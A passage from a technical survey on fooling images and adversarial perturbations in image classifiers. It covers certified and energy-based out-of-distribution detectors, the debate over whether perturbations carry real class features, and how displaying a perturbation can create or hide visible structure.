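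The "none" class gave erratic results on noise multiplied by 10,000. For CIFAR-10, the networks accepted an average of 20% of these inputs, with an error bar of 20 points. Five training runs would give exactly that result if four networks rejected everything and one accepted everything. An ordinary extra logit grows linearly like the others, so which logit is largest far from the data depends on how training happened to set the weights.

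Rashid and colleagues' own method, PreLoad, removes this element of chance. It computes the extra logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights only:

o₍K+1₎ = w · h(x)² + b

If the features grow without limit, their squares eventually exceed any weighted sum of the features, and the network answers "none". PreLoad rejected all the scaled noise in every test, but on valid images it was about as good as the ordinary "none" class (6.0% against 5.7% for CIFAR-10). This suggests that unlimited growth contributed little to the errors on real pictures and normal noise.

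### Energy scores and OpenMax

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, which might help to identify an empty image. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, keeps that level:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(oⱼ)

In the "lion" example, with one logit at 12 and 999 at zero, the energy is about −12. If every logit falls by 100, the energy rises to about 88 but the confidence stays at 99.4%. A detector that rejects high-energy images could distinguish the two cases.

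Ordinary training does not determine this overall level, so energy fine-tuning adds a loss that pushes the energy of genuine images below one margin and the energy of unrelated images above another. In the table above, energy fine-tuning did better than the ordinary network on all five datasets. The comparison with outlier exposure is uneven because the energy networks were fine-tuned for ten passes through the data after ordinary training, while the outlier exposure networks were trained from scratch. When Rashid and colleagues also applied outlier exposure as fine-tuning, the energy method was better on three datasets and worse on two.

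OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), uses the whole pattern of logits instead of their overall level.

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network labelled correctly.
2. Fit a distribution to the largest distances between those images' logits and the average.
3. For a new image, measure how far its logits lie from the average of each high-scoring class, and lower that class's logit if the distance is unusually large.
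4. Give the total amount removed to a new class, "unknown", and apply softmax to the enlarged list.

A photograph of one shark species normally raises the logits for other shark species too. A fooling image that raises only one shark logit would have an unusual pattern of logits, so OpenMax might reject it even at 99% softmax confidence.

OpenMax and the energy score need little or no change to the network, and both could catch fooling images optimised only for the softmax score. They might miss images optimised for the detector's score as well. The reversible network that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built could produce an image that looked like one photograph but had exactly the logits of another. Both methods depend only on the logits, so neither could distinguish that image from the photograph whose logits it shares.

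### Noise optimised against the new network

Failing to find a confidently labelled image is weak evidence that a network is safe, and low-confidence training makes that evidence weaker. If the network assigns equal probability to every class at a noise image and all around it, the gradient there can be exactly zero. Gradient ascent then has no direction to follow, even if a confidently labelled image lies slightly farther away. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their searches from several points near each image and added a random search that needs only the network's outputs. They found that ACET and ATOM, which trains on the hardest available outliers, were much less resistant to attack than earlier tests had suggested.

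A certified upper bound on confidence avoids this problem because it holds for every image within a given distance of a starting image, including those that no search has tried. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) compute one by interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every later value in the network. For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with both inputs at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, its largest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0 and its smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1. After the last layer, the ranges of the logit differences give an upper limit on confidence. Their method, GOOD, trains the network to make this limit low around unrelated pictures.

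Both papers measure how well confidence separates genuine images from noise using the AUC, the probability that a random genuine image gets a higher confidence than a random noise image. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed AUC is the AUC if every noise image had the highest confidence the bound allows.

On uniform noise, GOOD achieved a guaranteed AUC of 100.0% for MNIST with ε = 0.3, 99.8% for SVHN with ε = 0.03 and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. It had trained on small photographs, not on noise. The MNIST guarantee covers changes as large as those in Hein and colleagues' optimised noise. The CIFAR-10 version with the 99.0% guarantee was worse than a normally trained network at separating unfamiliar photographs, with an ordinary AUC of 70.0% on CIFAR-100 images compared with 84.3%. A version that applied the bound to only the easiest 80% of the training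 outliers had an ordinary AUC of 85.6% on the same images and still guaranteed 95.3% on uniform noise.

GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, because the ranges widen from layer to layer. Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and trains a small second network to estimate p(in|x), the factor that softmax lacks. Even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 100%, the combined confidence cannot exceed

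((K − 1)/K) · max p(in|x′) + 1/K

where the maximum is over all images x′ within ε of the starting image. With nine classes and a certified maximum of 0.2 for p(in|x′), no class can get more than 29%.

Meinke and colleagues compared these methods on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using smooth noise made like the noise in Hein and colleagues' tests. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01.

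| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUC before attack | AUC after attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.9% | 40.2% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| GOOD (80% version) | 87.4% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.9% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |

Outlier exposure went from nearly perfect separation to almost none when pixel values changed by less than three steps on an 8-bit scale. The ACET figure does not directly contradict the earlier 11.2% confidence, because Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with photographs as outliers and a much smaller ε. ACET's results also depend on the noise and the training images. In the 2020 comparison, ACET kept an AUC of 98.9% on uniform noise under attack at the same ε.

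Meinke and colleagues emphasise that ProoD's guarantees for CIFAR-10 exceed the measured robustness of ACET and ATOM on three of four test sets. The exception is smooth noise, the set closest to the subject here. GOOD protects much better against optimised noise but loses about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. On larger photographs of nine groups of animals, ProoD guaranteed an AUC of 52.7% on smooth noise, while attacks reduced the AUC of outlier exposure to 1.9%. ProoD's guarantee is a real improvement but only slightly better than guessing. None of the methods could guarantee a useful rejection rate at the cut-off that 95% of genuine images pass.

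Later work has mostly relied on testing instead of proof. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarially trained ones when each pixel may change by 8/255, about three times the limit in the table. *HALO* (2025) uses the 8/255 limit and 40-step gradient attacks, plus gradient-free attacks to check that vanishing gradients don't explain its robustness. *RODEO* (2025) uses attacks of up to 1,000 steps with ten random restarts. These attacks lower the rejection score for unfamiliar images and raise it for genuine ones.

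Detectors also need testing on genuine images, because a detector that rejects anything unusual can look robust. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating perturbed familiar images as unfamiliar. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) scores several noisy copies of each image and uses the median and spread of those scores. Using more than 25 copies brings little benefit. Stronger noise makes the method more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered images.

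A limit of 8/255 also excludes most of the searches in the fooling literature. When a search starts from a black canvas, the limit keeps every pixel almost black, but SPOOF can set a pixel to any brightness and a CPPN search replaces the whole image. A detector can therefore do well under this limit and still fail against the kind of search that Gupta and colleagues ran on their retrained networks.

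A search that may alter every pixel without limit could in principle arrive at a photograph of a lion, and a useful classifier must give that photograph high confidence. No remedy can therefore keep confidence low on every image the search might reach, so a remedy has to be judged by whether the images that still score highly look like lions.

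## The view that the perturbation contains real features of the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. On this view, a perturbation that makes a network label a dog "cat" would add something that real photographs of cats contain. Static or a blank canvas altered to score highly as "cat" could contain it too, even if people saw nothing there. People therefore could not tell whether an image has features typical of cats just by judging whether it looks like one.

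The experiments involved small changes to photographs. How far the argument extends to blank or noise images depends on whether the same patterns appear without a photograph underneath.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is

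E[y f(x)]

which is positive if the feature's sign tends to match the label. To measure robustness, they let an adversary choose the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)]

A feature is robust if its average correlation with the correct class stays positive even when small changes to the images are chosen to reduce it. A useful feature is non-robust if such changes can push that average below zero, because it can then indicate the wrong class.

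Suppose only two independent measurements distinguish lions from other animals. Mane size averages 1 for lions and −1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A faint texture averages 0.1 for lions and −0.1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. An adversary may change either measurement by up to 0.2.

| | Mane | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
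| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Log odds in favour of "lion" | 2 × measurement | 80 × measurement |

An image with both measurements at 0 gets a confidence of 50%. Raising the texture to 0.1, its average in lion photographs, adds 8 to the log odds and brings the confidence to 99.97%, even without a mane. Because this amount of texture is ordinary, the classifier can be confident without extrapolating. In the earlier example with two bell curves, near certainty required a value that almost never occurs.

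This is a small case of a model in which Ilyas and colleagues prove that training on worst-case perturbed examples leaves the estimated class averages unchanged but makes the classifier treat measurements as more variable than they are. A small change in the texture then has less effect on the classification, but the classifier loses some of the information the texture provides.

### The relabelling experiment

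To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every photograph of one class to the same other class.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly so that the classifier gives it the target class.
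4. Replace the correct label with the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
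|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it consistently pairs the visible objects with the wrong labels. If every dog is labelled "horse", a network that learns only from what people can see will call clean photographs of dogs "horse" and score close to 0%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal about the target classes from the perturbations.

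Results with random targets have another possible explanation. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes any link between the feature and the new label, but the perturbation then moves the feature by 0.1 toward that label. A new network could learn from this small shift in a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. When a fixed rule sets the targets, the same feature still strongly indicates the original class, so leakage cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy.

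In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until its features in a classifier's second-last layer matched those of a training image, then gave it that training image's label. When they used an ordinary classifier for the matching, the images still looked mostly like the unrelated photographs, but a network trained on them did well on normal test images. When they used a robust classifier instead, ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with some resistance to perturbations. They conclude that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

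Eric Wallace objected that the new network may merely copy the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying the old one's weights. The new network may still copy the features that the old one uses, but it could not classify clean photographs well unless those features were predictive. This answer is convincing for photographs because the final test uses unperturbed ones.

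### Networks trained on perturbed noise

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, who had earlier made the sparse fooling images, used noise instead of photographs in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). They generated noise images with values between −1 and 1, chose a label for each at random, and perturbed the noise so that a network trained on real images would give it that label. They then trained a second network only on the perturbed noise and tested it on real images.

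The table compares this with the relabelling experiment on real images, using random targets. The perturbation had a limit on the number of altered pixels, on its total length (the square root of the summed squared changes), or on the change to any one pixel. The pixel-count limit was 10 for MNIST, 35 for Fashion-MNIST and 150 for CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes.

| Tested on | Real images, few pixels | Real images, total length | Real images, each pixel | Noise, few pixels | Noise, total length | Noise, each pixel |
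|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 54.8% | 61.4% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.7% |

The second network classified digits and clothing about three times as accurately as guessing would, although it had not been trained on real images of either. Altering only ten pixels per noise image was enough for it to learn something about digits. Optimised noise can therefore contain information about real classes, at least for simple greyscale images.

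On CIFAR-10, the only one of the three datasets made of colour photographs, the second network did no better than chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs are too different, or that the network could not extract features from noise that also work on photographs. Either is possible, since the same kind of network reached 77% when the perturbation was added to photographs instead of noise. But this was the most direct test of the view's strongest claim, that the pattern in optimised noise predicts the class in real photographs. Using more noise images, up to 1.2 million, raised accuracy in several of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests but made little difference in others.

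The positive results also don't show that the features are non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a small perturbation can add faint robust features to starting images that contain none. Noise qualifies because it contains no object that would contradict the new label. The second network might have learned about digits from very faint strokes in the perturbed noise. Kumano and colleagues leave this open and claim only that the perturbations contain class features of some kind.

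### Why noise can teach a second network

Kumano and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. For the simple two-class network they analyse, the perturbation toward a label t, which is either 1 or −1, is

η = εt Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖

where the sum runs over the first network's training images xₖ with their labels yₖ, the λₖ are positive weights, and ε is the length of the perturbation. If the weights are equal and the classes equally common, this is a scaled copy of the difference between the two classes' average images. It may look like static, but it consists entirely of training images added together.

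This connects the feature view with the argument from linearity. Here, the perturbation follows weights that are a sum of training images, so the training images determine which small changes raise the score.

A second network can recover the pattern because the noise averages out. In a test on artificial data, the perturbation had a length of 0.78 spread over 10,000 pixel values, or about 0.008 per value, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58. Reversing the sign of every image labelled −1 and then averaging all 10,000 images shrinks the noise to about 0.006 per value but leaves the pattern at 0.008. In the theorem, the second network's decision depends on a weighted sum of this sort.

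The second network reached 99% accuracy in this test, compared with 50% for a network trained on noise without perturbations. With 100 perturbed images instead of 10,000, its accuracy was 65%. However, the "real" data were also random noise with randomly assigned labels, so no real feature distinguished the two classes, and the researchers measured accuracy on the first network's own training images. The perturbations carried information about which label each training image had received, which could not help with new images. A second network can thus learn from perturbations what the first network memorised, as well as what the first network learned about a class.

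The theorem promises that the second network will almost certainly agree with the first, and will correctly classify all the first network's training images. Its conditions are demanding:

- Both networks have one hidden layer and two classes, and train for an unlimited time.
- The first network's training images lie almost at right angles to one another, when each image is treated as a list of numbers. So do the perturbed noise images, which also limits the length of the perturbation.
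- There are at least as many noise images as training images, and the number of pixel values exceeds the square of the number of noise images. Both numbers must also be large.

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so the last condition allows fewer than 28 noise images. The right-angle condition is also strict. For 1,000 training images of equal length, the cosine of the angle between any two can be at most 1/3,000 even in the most favourable case, while two random images with 10,000 values typically have a cosine of around 1/100. The artificial test therefore broke these conditions and still succeeded, which suggests that they are stricter than necessary. Because of these conditions, the theorem also doesn't account for the MNIST results.

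### Perturbations with no image underneath

A sequel, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024; latest version January 2025), replaces the right-angle condition with a requirement that the hidden layer be very wide. The necessary width grows with at least the square of the number of pixel values, which for MNIST means about 615,000 hidden units before other factors. Training hardly changes the individual weights in such wide networks, so the network behaves almost linearly around its starting point. In tests on artificial data, 100 hidden units were enough.

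One version of the theorem is especially close to the case of a blank image. The researchers compute a perturbation for each training image, discard the image, and train the second network on the perturbations alone. That amounts to adding each perturbation to an image of zeros, although the first network's gradient still comes from a real image. For the simplest training cost, the perturbation for an image x has the direction of

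(T/N) Σ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + ξ

where T is the training time, N is the number of training images, and Φ is a positive weight that is larger for training images similar to x. The remainder ξ stays small, while the sum can grow with training time and with the number of pixels. A single perturbation can therefore hold a trace of the whole training set.

The two networks give a test image the same label if two weighted votes of the training images, one for each network, are both clear of a tie and favour the same class. Requiring the votes to agree comes close to assuming the result, because they largely determine the predictions of a very wide network. Kumano and colleagues do give a way to meet this requirement without assuming it: the test image should resemble the training images of one class fairly consistently and be unlike those of the other. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only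 raw pixel patterns, whereas deep networks use more abstract features. The analysis explains how a network can in principle learn a class from bare perturbations, but not what an ImageNet network responds to in an optimised black canvas.

### The perturbation as the signal and the image as noise

The experiments so far examine what a new network can learn from perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, examined how an existing network responds to them. They ran an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c through VGG19, an ImageNet network, and compared the three lists of 1,000 logits using the Pearson correlation,

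r = cov(L_b, L_c) / (σ_b σ_c)

where L_b and L_c are the logits for the perturbation and the sum, and σ_b and σ_c are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. Replacing L_b with L_a measures the image's share.

They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation correctly identified which one in 96% of those cases. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph had little influence on the logits, which still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph.

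A universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the labels of most images, had the opposite effect. When a pattern aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits for the combined image followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the photograph behaves like noise. They then used this idea to make universal perturbations from unrelated images instead of the network's training data, and report results comparable to those of methods that use that data.

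This is good evidence that some perturbations are meaningful to the network on their own. Feeding in a perturbation by itself also resembles placing it on a blank canvas. But correlation does not measure confidence. If the perturbation alone produced logits that were each one tenth of those for the sum, the correlation would still be 1. In the "lion" example, that would reduce the lead from 12 to 1.2 and the confidence from 99.4% to about 0.3%.

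The result also didn't hold for perturbations made for one particular image. The network's logits for such a perturbation alone had little correlation with its logits for the image plus the perturbation, so on this measure the perturbation behaved like noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues think that these perturbations form features of the target class only in combination with their images. Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations of this kind in the relabelling experiment, so the two findings seem to conflict.

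The two results may be compatible, because the correlation is computed for one perturbation at a time, while the new network in the relabelling experiment learns from tens of thousands. As the averaging example shows, a pattern that is weak in any single image can become clear across a large set. A perturbation that an existing network barely responds to by itself may still help another network learn the class.

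Fooling images fall between the two kinds. A search that starts from a black canvas adapts its changes to that canvas, but a uniform canvas has no objects or textures for the changes to combine with. A search that starts from noise could exploit chance patterns in that particular noise. Adding the finished perturbation to a different canvas would help show whether it carries the class by itself. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did not study blank canvases.

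### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network without teaching anything about the target class. The standard method follows the gradient toward the target class, and this may add real features by accident. If planes usually appear against blue sky, for example, the gradient that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and minimised

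L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here L is the training loss, f is the network to fool, the fᵢ are the ten other networks, and y is the correct label. The perturbation must fool f but not the other networks, so it has to avoid features that they share.

These perturbations fooled their intended network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a rule that moved every image to the next class in the list. The middle column shows the new network's accuracy on clean photographs. The last column shows how often it named the next class, as it would if it had learned only from the visible object.

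| Perturbation in the training images | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total length | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations. A network can therefore give an image the target label even when the image contains no features another network could use to learn that class.

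A second example uses almost blank images, all black in one class and all white in the other, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes and resist perturbations of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels had made it oversensitive, even though the classes differ only in overall brightness.

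Nakkiran also rejects the definition of a non-robust feature as empty. For any robust feature, someone can construct a fragile function that gives the same values on all real data, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose. The definition also covers any feature that combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. They reply that their experiment is stricter than the definition. A perturbation could reverse only the useless part of such a feature. When a fixed rule assigns the new labels, the new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and would classify clean photographs poorly.

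In their reply to the counterexample, Engstrom and colleagues agree that such perturbations exist. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so removing errors such as overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust. They also think the counterexample supports their view, because the perturbations from which networks did not learn the class also did not fool other networks. In their own tests, the same perturbations most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the perturbed images.

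In a less secure part of their reply, Engstrom and colleagues write that networks trained under the fixed rule learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible objects. Nakkiran's results with standard perturbations support this when the limit is on total length, with 33.2% for the non-robust features and 27.3% for the visible objects. When the limit is on each pixel, the figures are 23.7% and 40.4%. Which kind of feature a network learns more from seems to depend on how researchers make the perturbation.

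Both sides accept that an ordinary gradient search often picks up features that predict the class and that a different search can avoid them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the two outcomes as different kinds of adversarial example and calls those that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) addresses a separate question, and argues that people can sometimes see the features.

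A 99% score on an altered canvas therefore doesn't show which kind of pattern produced it. A search that scores images with a single network isn't designed to favour or avoid features that other networks share. Shared features are more likely when a second network gives the same label, as happened with many of the CPPN images. The relabelling experiment would test this more directly by training a new network on SPOOF's dotted black canvases, each with its target label, and measuring its accuracy on real photographs. Accuracy well above chance would show that the dots carry information about the classes. Failure would be harder to interpret, as it was for CIFAR-10 noise, because a network might be unable to apply what it had learned from scattered dots to photographs.

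## What can be learned by looking at the perturbation

If an optimised canvas contains features of its target class, some of them might be visible. They are easier to look for when the canvas starts blank, because it contains nothing else. If every pixel starts at the same value c, subtracting c from every pixel of the finished image recovers the perturbation exactly.

Subtracting a photograph from its perturbed version can still leave a visible trace of the photographed object. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and computed perturbations that push networks away from the correct label without targeting another. For each photograph, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, ten from each of 270 networks. People who saw only the averages picked the photograph's class from a list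 of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. They were mostly recognising a negative of the object, because a perturbation can lower the score for "shark" by reducing the contrast of the shark. Any shape in a perturbation computed on a uniform canvas must have another origin, because the canvas contains no object to cancel.

The colour of the canvas still limits which perturbations can appear. Pixels on a black canvas can only get brighter, so a pattern that requires darker patches cannot appear in full, whereas pixels on a mean grey canvas can get brighter or darker. If the starting image is noise, the experimenter has to keep that exact image and subtract it from the final one, because subtracting only its average colour leaves the noise mixed in with the perturbation.

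### How display choices create or hide structure

A perturbation contains negative numbers and often very small ones, so someone has to decide how to turn it into a picture.

Anyone displaying a perturbation must first decide what to add or subtract, and whether to reverse the sign. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started their search from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. Any light and dark areas in that average therefore appear in every picture, although the search did not produce them. Menn and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, multiplied their perturbations by −1 before displaying them because they expected to find negatives of the photographed objects.

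Rescaling can change a picture even more. Suppose one pixel changes by 1 and all the others by at most 0.01. If the whole range is stretched to fit between black and white, the other pixels look like an even grey, but if the extreme pixel is clipped first, their pattern fills the full range of contrast. Menn and Lee gave their perturbations the same mean and variance as the training images, which makes the contrast more like a photograph's. Before they had a network classify the MNIST perturbations, they set every value above 0.000005 to 1 and every other value to 0, because MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 or 1. This turns differences of a few millionths into solid strokes.

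Averaging over runs or networks removes whatever varies between them. If the noise in 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would shrink it about 52-fold and leave a shared pattern at full strength. But an ear that appears at the top left in one run and the bottom right in another becomes two faint smudges in the average. Menn, Feng and colleagues met this problem when they aimed at a particular class. There are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so the changes tended to cancel out. Averaging can also leave structure that is hard to interpret, such as the halos that Menn and Lee saw around objects in many averaged perturbations and could not explain. An average over 270 networks shows what those networks have in common, which may differ from what any one of them responded to.

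### The best perturbation for 3s and 7s

A perturbation can be unreadable even when there is no display problem and the model is very simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model mislabelled 1.6% of the digits. As in the earlier linear example, the most damaging change to each pixel is ε times the sign of its weight, added or subtracted depending on the digit. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. Yet they report that a person looking at this perturbation would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

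Every part of this model can be inspected, so we can work out why. Taking the sign of the weights discards their size, so a pixel with a weight of 0.001 changes as much as one with a weight of 0.5, and the many unimportant pixels clutter the picture. The weights also describe the difference between the two digits, not the shape of either. The perturbation towards "3" is therefore the same pattern as the perturbation towards "7", with every sign reversed.

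For the same classifier and aim, the picture also depends on how the perturbation's size is limited. If its total length is fixed instead of the change to each pixel, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights themselves, so it shows which pixels matter most.

In a linear model, adding the pattern would shift the score by the same amount whether the image underneath was a blank canvas or a digit. A confident label on a meaningless-looking canvas is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses complicated or alien features. This classifier uses 784 weights and a constant, and it classifies more than 98% of digits correctly.

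### Class images and the search that makes them

Gradient ascent with no other constraint usually produces images that people cannot recognise, as Nguyen and colleagues found with AlexNet. Simonyan and colleagues used nearly the same method on a similar ImageNet network and got pictures that they describe as understandable, with several aspects of a class's appearance combined in one image. They looked for the image I that maximises

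S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit for class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Simonyan and colleagues searched for images that raise a class's logit, whereas most searches for fooling images raise its softmax probability. They chose the logit because a search can also raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. When they tried the probability instead, the class was less prominent in the images. Part of a fooling image labelled "lion" with 99% confidence may therefore serve to lower the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", and that part need not look like a lion.

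The other difference is the penalty, and a linear classifier shows what it does. The logit w·x has no maximum, but w·x − λ‖x‖² is greatest at

x = w / (2λ)

Each pixel now changes in proportion to its weight. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 changes 500 times as much as one with a weight of 0.001, so unimportant pixels add less clutter. In a deep network, the penalty likewise favours changes that raise the score a lot for their size. The penalty Nguyen and colleagues tried on AlexNet had a similar but weaker effect.

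Goodfellow and colleagues object to reading much into such structure. They argue that the regular shapes in the CPPN images come from assumptions built into the search and are not especially able to fool a network. As evidence, they cite noise images that a network labelled "airplane" after a single gradient step. They displayed these images to confirm that the step had not produced a picture of an aeroplane, and the images still looked like static.

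The same objection applies to Simonyan and colleagues, since a penalty on pixel values is also an assumption about what the image should be like. But visible structure can still be informative where it appears, even though the static shows that a high score does not require it. The penalty is the same for every class and contains no information about any of them, so any consistent difference between the pictures for two classes must come from the network. General qualities such as smoothness or repetition may come from the search, but red stitches that appear for "baseball" and not for "remote control" probably come from the network.

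### Recognisable parts in perturbations

Some researchers think that perturbations look like noise mainly because they are usually computed for one image at a time. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, argue that such a perturbation reflects the peculiarities of its image and is a poor guide to the classifier. A single perturbation that has to work on many images should reveal more, provided that the target class is the same for all of them.

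*Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, an earlier paper by the same group (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues), applied this to VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet network.

1. Start with a perturbation of zero and a random set of 256 photographs.
2. Change the perturbation step by step to raise the average probability of the target class over batches of these photographs, while limiting its total length.
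3. Once the average reaches 80%, run the perturbation by itself through the network's convolutional layers and average their outputs into a rough map of activity.
4. Multiply the perturbation by five where the map exceeds a threshold, and erase it everywhere else.
5. Return to the search, and repeat the filtering every 50 steps until step 300.

For "nail" and other classes, the perturbation contains geometric shapes that Jalwana and colleagues say people can associate with the label. They conclude that the evidence for a mismatch between networks and human perception is much weaker than others had claimed.

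The method uses no outside picture of a nail, so the shapes depend on the network. But the filter repeatedly strengthens whatever already stands out, which would tend to turn a faint, scattered pattern into a compact one. Jalwana and colleagues also chose the 80% level for visual clarity. The pictures are good evidence that an ordinary network can respond to recognisable shapes, but weaker evidence about typical fooling images, which are made without such a filter.

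There are better measurements for the averaged perturbations described earlier, though they were made on photographs. Menn and Lee compared these perturbations with random patterns of the same strength on CIFAR-10. Four networks classified 94% of unaltered images correctly. Changing every pixel at random by plus or minus 0.03 reduced this to 82%, and the strongest averaged perturbations reduced it to 12%. Menn, Feng and colleagues then split their ImageNet perturbations at the outline of the object. The part inside reduced accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The part outside covered a larger area but reduced accuracy only to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

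These results mostly concern removing an object that is already there. Making a fooling image instead requires adding a class to an empty canvas, and there is less evidence about that. When Menn, Feng and colleagues perturbed an image of a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the changes, averaged over networks, made the fur more orange and the stripes stronger. Perturbing a hen towards "cock" gave it a larger, redder crest. They used closely related pairs because different networks make similar changes for them. A blank canvas doesn't closely resemble any class, so there may be many ways to turn it into a "tiger", and the average over networks could be featureless even if each perturbation had recognisable parts.

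### When a clear picture misleads

A recognisable picture can also mislead us about the network. Feature visualisation uses gradient ascent to produce a picture that strongly activates one unit inside a network, usually with extra constraints that make the picture easier to read. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this picture is unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

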